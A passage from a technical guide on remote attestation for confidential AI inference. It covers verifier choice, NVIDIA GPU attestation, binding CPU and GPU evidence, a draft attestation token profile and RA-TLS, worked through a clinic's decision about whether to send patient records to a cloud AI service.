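If the clinic accepts approval from either of two verifiers, it can keep working when one is down, but an attacker has two verifiers to target and needs to fool only one. Requiring approval from both protects against a single bad verifier but doubles the downtime. Requiring approval from any two of three protects against one bad verifier and tolerates one outage, if the clinic can find three verifiers that handle its server.

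The verifiers should also use different software and reference values. Two services that use the same parsing library and the same reference values from the cloud provider are likely to make the same mistake. Using several verifiers exposes the evidence to more companies, and the AI service might have to produce several quotes because each verifier may require its own nonce.

When Intel Trust Authority and NRAS are used together, Intel appraises the CVM and NVIDIA appraises the GPUs, so each component gets only one appraisal. One wrong verdict is enough to admit a bad component, and an outage at either service prevents the token from being issued. This division has the weaknesses of both two-verifier rules in the table.

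### Attesting the verifier

A verifier can run in a TEE and attest itself. Azure Attestation performs its critical operations in an SGX enclave, and the certificate for its signing key contains a quote from that enclave. The clinic can check the quote, confirm that its report data contains the hash of the signing key, and compare the enclave's signer with the expected value, which the clinic has to request from Microsoft through Azure support. Microsoft announces a new value two months before using it and stops using the old one three months after the announcement.

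Comparing only the signer gives fairly weak assurance, because it would not detect a version that Microsoft itself had changed to approve a particular server.

Intel offers a more detailed check, but only after a token has been issued. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) describes a program that takes the token and retrieves the stored quotes of every Intel service that helped produce it. The program validates the quotes and checks each service against the list of versions permitted at the time. Intel keeps the records for two years. Because the list and the certificates used for validation are both Intel's, the tool would more readily catch an intruder who replaced one of the services than a decision by Intel to permit a bad version.

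To check the verifier's SGX quote, the clinic needs Intel's verification libraries, collateral and somebody who understands them, and with those it could verify the TDX quote itself. An attested verifier makes most sense for a clinic that wants to audit a sample of tokens each month and leave the daily verification to someone else.

### Evidence that brings its own checking code

*TrustMee* addresses a different weakness: a verifier needs new code for each type of evidence, and that code runs with the verifier's full privileges or, in Veraison, in a separate process. The 2026 design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues lets the server name the program that should check its evidence. The verifier fetches this program, a component in the portable WebAssembly format, and runs it in a sandbox without access to the signing key.

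A malicious server could name a component that approves everything. The verifier therefore records the component's hash and any signer in the verdict, and the policy must list which hashes and signers are acceptable. The verifier must also select the policy without using the component's output. Otherwise a hostile component could report that the evidence came from a TDX machine and so make the verifier apply the TDX rules.

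Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built the design into Trustee and timed it over 50 runs per setting, leaving out network delays:

- For AMD reports, verification took 3.67 times as long as in ordinary Trustee. Letting the host do the cryptography cut this to 1.47 times.
- For TDX quotes, it took 3.17 times as long as the same checking library outside the sandbox, but was 3.3% faster than the version Trustee ships, which uses a slower Intel library.
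- Compiling a component for the first time took 272 milliseconds for TDX and 514 for AMD. Sending the whole component along with the evidence added 3 to 4 megabytes.

This overhead is small for a check at the start of a session, and the sandbox limits the damage that parsing bugs can do. But its compiler has had two publicly documented bugs on Intel and AMD processors that could have let code escape the sandbox.

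The design does not protect the clinic from a dishonest operator, because it assumes that no attacker controls the verifier. An approved component with faulty logic can still produce wrong verdicts for its own platform. A clinic that uses only one type of processor also gains little from the design's easy support for many types.

The clinic might gain more from components for the software layers. One opens the policy file of a confidential container system and lists the permitted images, commands and debug settings. Ordinary Trustee reports only the file's hash, so the clinic would have to approve a new hash after every change to the file, even a harmless one.

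### A choice for the clinic

A small clinic without security staff could reasonably use Intel Trust Authority in a background check, accept only tokens that list its own policy as matched, and audit a few tokens a month with Intel's tool. It would be relying heavily on Intel, but it already does that by accepting TDX.

A hospital group with its own security team should require verdicts from both a local verifier it runs and Intel. The cloud provider's verdict can be a third condition, but should never replace either of the others. If the local and Intel verdicts differ, the group should withhold the records and keep both tokens and the evidence. The cause may only be that one verifier has newer collateral, which the team can check using the evidence.

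## Checking a GPU

A successful check of the CVM does not cover the GPU, where the AI model processes the patient records in plaintext. The GPU has its own memory and firmware, and the cloud provider can tap PCIe, the link between the GPU and the processor. The clinic must therefore verify that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA part, runs known firmware and is in confidential mode.

Confidential mode blocks the host from most of the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) read the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 GPU from the host, four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned data with the mode off, but only 1,042 (about 0.02%) did with it on, and nearly all the rest returned zero. The firewall that blocks these reads also blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 readable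 fields do, and the researchers called on the company to do so.

### The encrypted session

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard for authenticating a device, requesting signed measurements from it and agreeing on encryption keys. NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM starts the exchange, and a small processor on the GPU responds. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it. An H100 has 44 of these keys, for different kinds of traffic.

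The keys are needed because the GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory. Software in the CVM encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer, which the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its protected memory.

The session exists before the clinic has checked anything, so the clinic cannot tell from encryption alone what is at the other end. To find out, it needs the attestation report, the GPU's signed response to an SPDM request for measurements.

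### The check in order

Gu and colleagues traced the check through NVIDIA's software. The nonce in step 4 comes from *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which used an H200 GPU with a TDX CVM.

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for its identity and one for the key that signs reports. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root.
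2. As with Intel's root, the verifier relies on its own stored copy of the root certificate. It then checks the chain.
3. It asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The protocol for this is called OCSP.
4. It sends the GPU a nonce.
5. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records and a block of "opaque data". The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
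6. The verifier reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS from the opaque data. The VBIOS is firmware stored on the GPU board.
7. It downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each version. A manifest is a signed list of acceptable measurements with its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against another stored root.
8. It compares the records in the report with the manifests.
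9. If everything passes, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The device identity key is in fuses that NVIDIA burns during manufacturing. The key that signs reports, the attestation key, is new for each combination of chip and early firmware:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The GPU signs the attestation key's certificate with the device identity key. As with AMD's VCEK, different firmware gives a different attestation key. The verifier also has to check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the findings a verdict can contain, has a separate entry for this check.

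The versions in the report determine which manifests the verifier downloads. A GPU with two-year-old firmware can therefore pass against two-year-old manifests, so the clinic needs its own minimum versions for the driver and the VBIOS. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is a good starting point because it lists the supported combinations and the status of their manifests. NVIDIA sometimes puts a certificate on hold, which is a revocation it can later lift. The verdict then includes a warning, and the clinic should refuse the GPU until somebody finds out the reason for the hold.

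### The driver is not in the "driver" measurements

The driver manifest has a misleading name. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified kernel driver and still passing the check. According to the reply, the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself.

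The driver negotiates the session keys, so a malicious driver could decrypt the records. The clinic has to check the driver through the CPU evidence. For example, the driver could be on a read-only disk whose top hash is in the measured start-up options.

### What the researchers observed and what they inferred

NVIDIA keeps most of the GPU's firmware secret, so Gu and colleagues studied it from the outside, using one H100 attached to a CVM on an AMD server. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to closed libraries and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

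| Part of the system | Basis for the account |
|---|---|
| Certificates and attestation report | Observed, by extracting them from the running software |
| SPDM session and its keys | Observed on the driver's side |
| Start-up order of the GPU's internal processors | A forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, since the handover happens inside the chip |
| Derivation of the attestation key | Not directly observable, because it happens inside the GPU |
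| Which internal processor produces the report | Unclear: an NVIDIA talk names one processor, and the patents name another |
| Protection of the AI program's own data | Partly inferred, because the software that sends it is closed |

It is unclear which processor produces the report, but this makes little difference to the clinic, which has to trust both. How the attestation key is derived matters more, because the clinic has only NVIDIA's word that the fused secret cannot leave the chip.

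*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some evidence on the last row. While copying 8.25 GiB from a newer B200 GPU to a CVM, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. This suggests that bulk data crosses the link encrypted, although they measured speed and did not audit security.

Gu and colleagues' security findings concern this traffic more than attestation. For example, the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue's headers and pointers readable. A hostile host could use them to follow the GPU's activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. Attestation does not detect such weaknesses, because the affected software and firmware are the approved versions.

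### Confidential mode and the ready state

A successful result does not prove that the GPU is in confidential mode. NVIDIA's attestation software also works on GPUs outside that mode, and the company's list of claims has no explicit entry for the mode. The mode may be among the 64 measurements, but these have generic numbered names in the manifests, so the clinic cannot easily tell.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues would fix this with a "purpose" claim, which would stop anyone from passing off a report made for another use, such as managing the data centre. In the sample token, the claim's value is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", meaning confidential computing through staging buffers. Until the clinic's verifier supports the claim, the clinic can require the CVM's start-up software to query the GPU's confidential computing mode and stop if it is off. The CPU measurements then show whether that software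 was loaded.

In confidential mode, the GPU cannot run workloads until someone sets it to the ready state. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but according to NVIDIA's documentation, attestation does not set the ready state automatically. A user or management program has to do so with a command that needs administrator rights in the CVM, and a careless start-up script could run that command without checking anything.

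The clinic should therefore treat the ready state as a safeguard for the AI service, not as evidence. It should look for a start-up script that runs the check first, but it should still appraise the GPU's report itself.

### Local or remote verification

The clinic can have the GPU's report sent to NVIDIA's verification service, NRAS, or use NVIDIA's software to appraise it locally.

| | Local | Remote |
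|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | Software on a machine the user chooses | NVIDIA |
| What NVIDIA receives | Requests for manifests and certificate status | The GPU's evidence |
| What the clinic has to trust | NVIDIA's manifests and the machine that runs the software | NVIDIA's manifests and its verification service |
| If NVIDIA's services are down | No new manifests or certificate status | No verdict |

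"Local" often means inside the CVM, as in NVIDIA's quick-start instructions. The AI service then checks its own GPU, and the result is only as reliable as the software in the CVM. This check helps the service decide when to set the ready state. The clinic gets stronger assurance if the service also forwards the GPU's report, because a verifier outside the CVM can check the same signature.

NVIDIA's verdict consists of one overall token and a separate signed set of claims for each device. The overall token contains a digest of each set, and the clinic's software has to confirm that the digests match. For each GPU, it should also require:

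- matching nonces, valid certificates and a good revocation status;
- a valid signature on the report and a matching firmware identifier;
- manifests with valid signatures and the right versions;
- a successful comparison of measurements;
- secure boot on and debugging off.

### Matched, unmatched and mismatched measurements

NVIDIA's current claims format reports the comparison of measurements only as "success" or "fail". The draft by Kostal and colleagues is more informative because it sorts the measured components into three groups.

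| Result | Meaning | Components in the sample token | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The measurement satisfies a reference value | A security processor and the hardware configuration | Accept |
| Unmatched | The verifier found no reference value | The fuses and some firmware microcode | Refuse, except for named components |
| Mismatched | A reference value exists, but the measurement does not satisfy it | None | Refuse |

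An unmatched component must not count as a pass, because any measurement would give the same result. If an attacker found a way to change the microcode in the sample, its new hash would also be unmatched. A verifier that checks only for mismatches would pass a GPU against an empty manifest.

The sample token nevertheless rates the GPU "affirming", with good marks for hardware, executables and configuration. The token is an illustration, not a record of a real machine, since its hardware model decodes to GH100, an NVIDIA Hopper chip, while its measurements carry the name of a chip from the later Blackwell generation. But a clinic that accepted every "affirming" status would accept a real token like it. The token also rates the TDX processor "affirming", although the processor's patch status is OutOfDate.

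NVIDIA (2026) is more lenient with its networking devices and switches, telling verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. This prevents needless failures, but it leaves those components unchecked. The clinic could instead ask NVIDIA why a value is missing and list the component as an exception for one firmware version. Any other unmatched component would still block the GPU.

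Mismatches can also be harmless. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not account for the change, so repaired GPUs failed attestation. According to NVIDIA, these failures are not a security vulnerability, and a newer driver fixes them. The clinic should wait for that update and repeat the check, because a failed comparison alone does not show whether a repair or an attack caused it.

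### Several GPUs and the Blackwell generation

With several GPUs, the clinic needs a passing report from every one it expects. The other changes depend on how the GPUs exchange data.

On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe gives one CVM eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, so the clinic has 12 devices to check. The switches matter because this mode does not encrypt NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, so parts of a patient record could pass through a switch in plaintext. Someone who can tap those connections could read the data even if all 12 devices pass attestation. NVIDIA's claims can also list each GPU's connections to the switches, which could help a verifier spot an unattested switch.

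Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink in hardware. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support this for up to eight GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s this way in a TDX CVM. Each GPU had its own SPDM session, so a valid report from one GPU is not enough to verify the other seven.

NVIDIA's list of claims has no entry for link encryption, so the clinic should ask the provider which mode the server uses and how the evidence shows it. It should also ask whether the encryption runs from GPU to GPU or ends at the switches, because if it ends at the switches, the clinic still needs their reports. Google Cloud's interface for GPU evidence has separate fields for a single GPU, Protected PCIe and multi-GPU secure passthrough, so a policy written for one may not work for another.

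Software written for Hopper also needs testing before the service moves to Blackwell. For example, NVIDIA's description of its architecture check still mentions only Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues so far covers only servers whose GPUs are assumed not to share confidential data over NVLink. An AI model that is too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which then exchange data, so the clinic could not rely on the draft's verdict for a service that splits its model this way.

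## Confirming that the GPU and the processor belong together

The clinic can hold a valid TDX quote and a valid GPU report and still not know whether they came from the same server. A quote has no field for a GPU, and NVIDIA's claims about a GPU contain nothing about the processor it is attached to. A dishonest operator could run the CVM on one machine, fetch a report from a confidential GPU on another, and process the patient records on an ordinary GPU whose memory the host can read. This attack works whenever the CVM's software does not check which GPU it is using.

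The two chips don't strictly have to be in the same case. The host controls the PCIe connection, so in principle it could forward the traffic to a GPU in another rack. As long as the CVM's encrypted session ended at the GPU that signed the report, the host would see only ciphertext. The clinic therefore needs to know where that session ends.

Red Hat's (2026) conditions for extending a CVM's protection to a GPU include a secure channel between the two and attestation before use. Binding is the further requirement that the channel and the attestation involve the same GPU. There are four ways to attempt this, listed here from weakest to strongest.

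| Binding | What it shows | What an attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| One nonce in both reports | Both reports are recent | Any genuine confidential GPU, and the program that assembles the evidence |
| Hash of the GPU evidence in the quote | The CVM's software had this GPU report | Any genuine confidential GPU, and a way to get its report into the CVM's software |
| Measured software that checks the GPU over its own session | The CVM's session ends at this GPU | The measured software or GPU driver, or a key that signs quotes or GPU reports |
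| Hardware binding (TDISP) | The processor also controls which device can reach the CVM's private memory | Firmware in the processor or GPU, the software that accepts the GPU, or a signing key |

### One nonce in both reports

The clinic sends one nonce, which the CVM puts into its report data and the GPU also signs. This shows that both reports were created after the request, so a GPU report saved last month can't be reused.

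A GPU signs any nonce it receives, so an attacker can rent a confidential GPU for an hour, forward the clinic's nonce to it and attach the signed response to the CVM's quote. If the program that assembles the evidence runs outside the CVM, the cloud provider can do this without breaking any security protection.

A more elaborate nonce does not help. Software could, for example, hash the finished quote and give the GPU that hash as its nonce. This would tie the GPU report to that quote, but the rented GPU would sign the hash too.

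### A hash of the GPU evidence in the quote

In the opposite order, the CVM's software collects the GPU reports first and then requests a quote with this value in the report data:

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key ‖ SHA-384(GPU report 1) ‖ … ‖ SHA-384(GPU report n))

The verifier repeats the calculation with the reports it received. If anyone between the server and the clinic swapped a GPU report, the result would not match the signed value. On Azure, the hash has to go into user_data, as the nonce and key do.

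The hash does not show where the software got the reports. A program that downloads a GPU report from another server and hashes it will get an equally valid quote. To exploit this, an attacker needs a way to supply the other server's report, such as an unmeasured script in the CVM or an interface that accepts GPU evidence over the network.

In *CCxTrust*, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) addressed the same problem for a CVM and a TPM. They assume an attacker who may combine fabricated reports to pass verification. In their design, the TEE passes its measurements to the TPM, and the platform combines the evidence from both into one signed report. On an AMD SEV-SNP server with a TPM chip, they measured a 24% gain in attestation efficiency. Their protected version of the TPM performed about 16% worse than a standard one. Their architecture includes GPUs but their prototype does not, so the results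 do not show that the method works for the clinic's server.

Putting the CPU and GPU reports in one file is also weaker evidence that they belong together than covering both with one signature. In the Kubernetes design by Asad and colleagues, a server's combined report includes the GPU evidence, and the verifier checks it alongside the CPU measurement. With any product of this kind, the clinic should ask whether the CPU's signature covers the GPU evidence. If it does not, the two reports could have come from different machines.

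### Measured software that checks the GPU

The CVM's driver is in the best position to know which GPU it is using, because it both sets up the SPDM session and fetches the GPU's report. A small measured program in the CVM can build on this:

1. It takes the clinic's nonce, creates the connection key and has the driver open a session with each GPU.
2. It derives a separate nonce for each GPU from the clinic's nonce, the public key and the GPU's number. SHA-256 would do, since its 32-byte output fits NVIDIA's nonce format.
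3. It gets each GPU's report through the driver and confirms that the GPU that signed it is the one at the other end of the session.
4. It checks that confidential mode is on and sets the GPU to the ready state.
5. It hashes the reports into the report data, requests a quote and sends everything to the clinic.

The clinic recomputes the nonces and the hash, checks that the quote's measurements cover this program and the driver, and appraises the GPU reports with its own verifier. Renting a GPU elsewhere no longer helps an attacker, because the measured program requests reports only from GPUs it has a session with.

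The attacker now has to find a bug in the program or the driver, alter one of them without changing the measurements, or forge a signature. Resets are another weak point. Alibaba Cloud notes that the host can still reset a confidential GPU, which ends the session. If the software then reconnects without repeating the check, it could send the next record to a different device. The program should close the clinic's connection after any reset and start again from the first step.

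*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype with integrated CPU and GPU attestation. The prototype ran a Llama-3 8B language model on commercially available hardware, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

The clinic should ask for at least this method and the hash together. This needs no new hardware, but the AI service's developer has to write the program and the clinic has to get somebody to review it.

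### Binding in hardware

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) has been part of the PCIe standard since version 6.0. It lets a CVM and a device work together without the staging buffers that current GPUs use. Intel calls its processor-side version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

Kardashevskiy (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, sets out four phases for adding the protocol to Linux, which also give a fair idea of how it works:

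1. The processor and the device encrypt the PCIe link.
2. The device locks its configuration, and the CVM reads a report on it and accepts or refuses the device.
3. The accepted device can read and write the CVM's private memory directly.
4. The CVM can check the device's certificates and measurements.

This is stronger than a software check because the processor keeps other devices out of the private memory. But the clinic still depends on measured software because, according to AMD, the guest retrieves the device's identity and configuration and establishes trust in it. A guest that accepted every device would also accept the wrong GPU, and the protected link would not prevent this.

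The clinic probably can't get this yet. Intel's Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores have the hardware for TDX Connect, and Intel expected the host software later in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell and Microsoft planned it for future Azure CVMs, but neither gave a date. For AMD, Linux kernel 6.19 added link encryption but only skeleton support for binding a device to a CVM. Kardashevskiy posted the second-phase patches for comment in February 2026.

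NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* still describes the older method for a CVM with one Hopper GPU, in which encrypted data passes through a bounce buffer (another name for a staging buffer). Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* mentions an encrypted bounce buffer even for servers with upcoming Rubin GPUs. A provider that advertises TDISP should be able to name the combination of processor, GPU, driver and kernel versions that supports it.

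### A borrowed GPU report

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed the danger of relying on evidence that contains no binding that survives a forged quote. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a certification key from an Intel processor by tapping its memory bus. With that key they could sign any TDX quote they wanted, and the platform still had the status UpToDate.

They then attacked two applications that relied on Dstack, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that run code) and one that provides a front end to a language model. They presented the forged quotes together with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, as if it came from their own. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation even though the workloads ran outside any TEE.

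NVIDIA's attestation worked as designed, and the GPU report was genuine and described a real GPU in good condition. One fault was in the CPU evidence, which is supposed to establish that approved software is running and communicating with the GPU. The other was that the GPU report didn't identify the computer the GPU belonged to, so it was as consistent with the forged CPU quote as with a real one.

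Adding a hash to the report data would not have stopped the attack. Someone who can forge a quote can also put the right hash into it, and can invent the measurements of a program that supposedly checked the GPU. A forged quote could also falsely claim that TDISP was in use, so TDISP would not help if the clinic learned about it only through the quote. The GPU would have to identify the processor in its own signed report, using something that an outsider cannot supply. An attacker could still succeed after that, but only by extracting the key from the machine that holds the GPU.

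The clinic should therefore trust a binding no more than the CPU signature it depends on. Chuang and colleagues needed physical access to a processor, but that processor could be outside the AI service's data centre.

### What Intel's composite token combines

Intel uses the term "composite attestation" for a process that relies on more than one verifier and returns claims about more than one TEE or device. This definition doesn't include a check of the connection between the parts, although the name suggests one. Intel's client software collects the TDX evidence and the GPU evidence independently and sends them in one request.

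Intel's sample token has separate sections for the CVM and the GPUs, but no claim that they belong together. The nonce in the CVM's section is "aaaaa", while both GPUs have a long nonce that starts with dfd20f. These are example values, but they show that the format allows unrelated nonces.

Intel also says that the GPU may be in a remote server, as long as its driver runs there too. The driver that negotiates the session keys is then on a machine that the CVM's quote does not describe, so the clinic should refuse this arrangement unless the remote server provides its own CPU evidence.

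The AI service can use the existing format of Intel's token to bind the CVM to its GPUs. The CVM's section includes runtime data from the service's software, and each GPU's section has a unique device identifier. The measured program could write the identifiers of its GPUs into the runtime data. The clinic could then check that they exactly match those in the GPU sections and that the number of GPUs matches the contract. A missing GPU may not show up in the same way on every server, because Intel's Go software collects evidence from every supported GPU, whereas its C software stops with an error if any GPU is unsupported.

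In another of Intel's samples, one GPU passes and one fails. Intel suggests that a relying party check each GPU's result and decide whether to stop using that GPU. That is reasonable for the server's operator, but the clinic cannot see which GPU will process a given record, so it should refuse the server if even one GPU fails.

The TDX section of the composite sample has the status OutOfDate, with six security advisories, but the overall GPU result is true. A policy that checks only that overall result would miss the TDX status and advisories.

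### A manual chain on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how a security firm tried to attest both parts of a real cloud server. The company had early access to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Intel's composite method did not work there in April 2025 because of compatibility problems, so the testers linked the two attestations themselves:

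1. The client sent a nonce. The server created a key pair and a self-signed certificate, then obtained a quote with the nonce and the certificate's hash in the report data.
2. The client checked the quote against Intel's root certificate, compared the measurements, and confirmed the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opened an encrypted connection and made sure the server used the same certificate.
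4. The server generated a second nonce and checked that confidential mode was on, that the GPU was not in development mode and that it was ready. It then had the GPU attested.
5. The client validated the resulting token with NVIDIA's service and applied its own policy.
6. The client uploaded the workload through the same server.

This is a version of the measured-software method. The client believes the GPU result because it arrives over a connection that ends in an attested CVM. This version shows that a customer can build the link without the cloud provider's help, but the clinic would need to improve two details.

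The server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server that the GPU evidence was new. The clinic should supply that nonce or derive it from its own nonce. The measurements may also have left out the GPU driver, which a setup script installed when the machine first started. In the part of the test that compared measurements, RTMR1 matched the expected value and RTMR2 stayed at zero. A client that checked only those registers might not have noticed a different driver, and CENSUS says the CPU side has to attest to the driver.

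The testers also found a bug in Intel Trust Authority and reported it to Intel. They describe the bug as non-malicious and advise clients to compare the fields in a token with the original quote. A clinic that runs a background check already has the quote, so the comparison takes little extra work.

### The draft by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

The draft profile by Kostal and colleagues would give the clinic a standard place for the verifier to state whether the GPU and the processor belong together, which Intel's composite token lacks. The current version is dated 19 July 2026 and expires on 20 January 2027. It is still an individual submission, meaning no IETF working group has adopted it.

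The draft's rule for releasing secrets is all-or-nothing, so the draft does not describe partly trustworthy servers or track which data goes to which GPU.

The claim that states whether the parts belong together is ear_all_submods_bound. Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether the components are provably bound to each other. The clinic should watch for three things:

- The claim is optional, although the all-or-nothing rule depends on it. A missing claim has to count as a refusal, as do "false" and "unknown".
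- The value is text, not a true-or-false value. In several programming languages, any non-empty text counts as true in a simple test, including the word "false". The software must compare the value with the exact text "true".
- The draft does not define what proof the verifier needs. One verifier might require a measured program and another might be content with matching nonces, so the clinic should get the method in writing.

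The clinic should also require the GPU's purpose claim to have the value that fits its server, such as "CC-Bounce-Buffer". The draft also mentions a TDISP mode, so this claim could eventually show which kind of link the server uses.

The draft assumes that the hardware stays fixed, so something has to block any GPU that appears after the software has collected the evidence. The draft does not specify what, but measured software in the CVM should do it because the host controls the PCIe connection.

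The draft also excludes confidential traffic between GPUs from what a "true" covers, so a clinic whose AI model runs across several GPUs needs separate evidence about those connections.

Software that reads these tokens will need updates as the draft changes. In the May version, Kostal and colleagues began the names of many of the CVM's claims with "azurevm". In the July version, they changed most of those prefixes to "tpm", so a program that looked for azurevm_debuggersdisabled would no longer find it.

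### What the sample token hides

The details of the draft's sample token are less reassuring than its main results, which look like a clear pass. The overall status, the TDX processor, the CVM and the GPU are all "affirming", and ear_all_submods_bound is "true".

| Part | Value in the sample | Problem | Rule for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX patch status | OutOfDate, with advisories INTEL-SA-01192 and INTEL-SA-01245 | At least one enforced fix is missing | Refuse, unless the policy has a dated exception for each advisory |
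| GPU measurements | Fuses and some firmware microcode unmatched | No reference value confirmed them | Refuse, except for components the policy names |
| Binding | "true" | No other claim shows how the verifier established it | Require "true" and a documented method |
| CVM programs | 2, the best normal score | The TPM evidence covers only PCRs 0 to 7 | Require evidence for the driver and the program that checks the GPU |
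| Code signing | tpm_signingdisabled is true | By the draft's definition, unsigned programs can load | Refuse until the provider explains the value |
| Key for delivering secrets | Listed twice under one name, with different values | The clinic could encrypt to the wrong key | Require identical values |

The patch status is the most serious problem, because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU. The verifier also gave the TDX hardware a score of 2 instead of 32, the score for known vulnerabilities. A 32 would have ruled out "affirming" for the TDX part, and the overall status should then have dropped too, if the verifier reports the worst status of any component. The draft has not settled that rule and still contains a note to check the definition, with a "current preference" for the lowest.

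The result may still be correct, because "affirming" means only that the server met the verifier's policy, which the clinic did not write. The token identifies the TDX policy as "tdx-default-v1", and a default policy may accept an out-of-date platform.

The clinic also cannot confirm from the token that the GPU and the CVM belong together. The CVM's runtime data contains a nonce, an identifier for the relying party and a key, but nothing about a GPU. The GPU's nonce differs from the token's other two nonces. It is 48 bytes long, so it could be a SHA-384 hash of data that includes something from the CVM, but no claim shows this. The verifier may have seen better proof in the raw evidence, which the sample leaves out.

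Some of these oddities surely arose just because the example was assembled by hand. For instance, the code-signing claim sits among several settings that exist only on Windows, and the sample machine runs Linux. But developers often copy a sample when they write a policy, and a policy that accepted this sample would let through every problem in the table.

The clinic should refuse a real token with these values and send no records. It should then ask the provider to install the missing Intel fixes, ask NVIDIA for the missing reference values, and ask the verifier's operator for the raw evidence and the binding method. If the provider needs a few days for the update, the clinic could grant a short exception for the two advisories after somebody reads them. It should not make an exception for the binding, because without the binding the GPU report may describe a machine that never processes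 the records.

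## Tying the evidence to a key and an encrypted connection

Even with good evidence about a TDX machine and its GPUs, the clinic could still be connected to a different machine whose operator passes on that evidence. The clinic therefore needs to know that the attested CVM holds the key at the other end of the connection.

### A key that only the CVM holds

As in the clinic's first exchange, the CVM puts a hash of its public key into the report data, so the signature on the quote covers it. The client then has to make two checks:

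1. It hashes the public key it received and compares the result with the report data.
2. It makes the other side prove that it has the private key, either by signing something new or by decrypting something.

Quotes and public keys are not secret, so anyone can copy a matching pair and pass the comparison. A client that skipped the comparison would accept a valid quote presented with any key, including an attacker's.

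The hash shows only that some software in the CVM requested a quote containing it. That software could have received the key from outside, where somebody else still has a copy. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists conditions that the platform has to meet. The CVM must generate the key itself and never export it, the code that handles the connection must run inside the CVM and be part of the measurements, and only signed code may request evidence. Without the last condition, if any program in the CVM can request a quote with report data of its choice, an intruder who controls one minor program can get a genuine quote for a key made elsewhere. The clinic has to confirm these conditions from source code or an audit.

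### The TLS 1.3 handshake

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A connection starts with a handshake, which in version 1.3 goes as follows:

1. The client sends a ClientHello message with a random value and a key share.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own random value and key share. Both sides now compute the same secret and derive handshake keys from it. These encrypt the rest of the handshake.
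3. The server sends its certificate, a CertificateVerify message and a Finished message. CertificateVerify is a signature over the handshake so far, made with the certificate's private key. Finished is a MAC over the same messages, which confirms that both sides have the same keys.
4. The client checks all this and sends its own Finished. Both sides derive application keys, which encrypt the actual data.

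The client can send data along with its Finished, so the handshake costs one round trip.

To see how the key shares work with small numbers, suppose both sides use 5 and 23. The client picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The client then divides 17⁶ by 23, the server divides 8⁷ by 23, and both get the remainder 12. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 17 but needs the 6 or the 7 to reach 12. With the numbers that TLS uses, nobody knows a practical way to find either secret number.

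A server can thus include in its evidence either its certificate key, which it normally reuses for many connections, or its key share, which is new for each one. Someone who steals the certificate key can impersonate the server on new connections but can't decrypt old ones.

### Attestation before the handshake

In *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018) describe RA-TLS, which puts the evidence in the server's certificate. They designed it for SGX enclaves, but a CVM can do the same. When the server starts, it creates a key pair, gets a quote containing the hash of the public key, and creates a self-signed certificate with the quote and Intel's collateral in extra fields. The client checks these fields during the normal TLS handshake, and the handshake's CertificateVerify message proves that the server has the private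 key.

RA-TLS adds no round trips, and it requires no changes to common TLS libraries because they let an application add its own certificate check. Knauth and colleagues built prototypes for three of them, OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS. The extra traffic comes mainly from the certificate, which grows from about 1,100 bytes to at least 11,000. Compression can roughly halve that size, and the certificate can omit the collateral if the client caches it.

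However, the evidence is as old as the key and contains no nonce from the client, so the client can judge its age only by the dates on the collateral. The quote covers the certificate key but not the connection, so anyone who copies the private key can present the same certificate from an ordinary machine.

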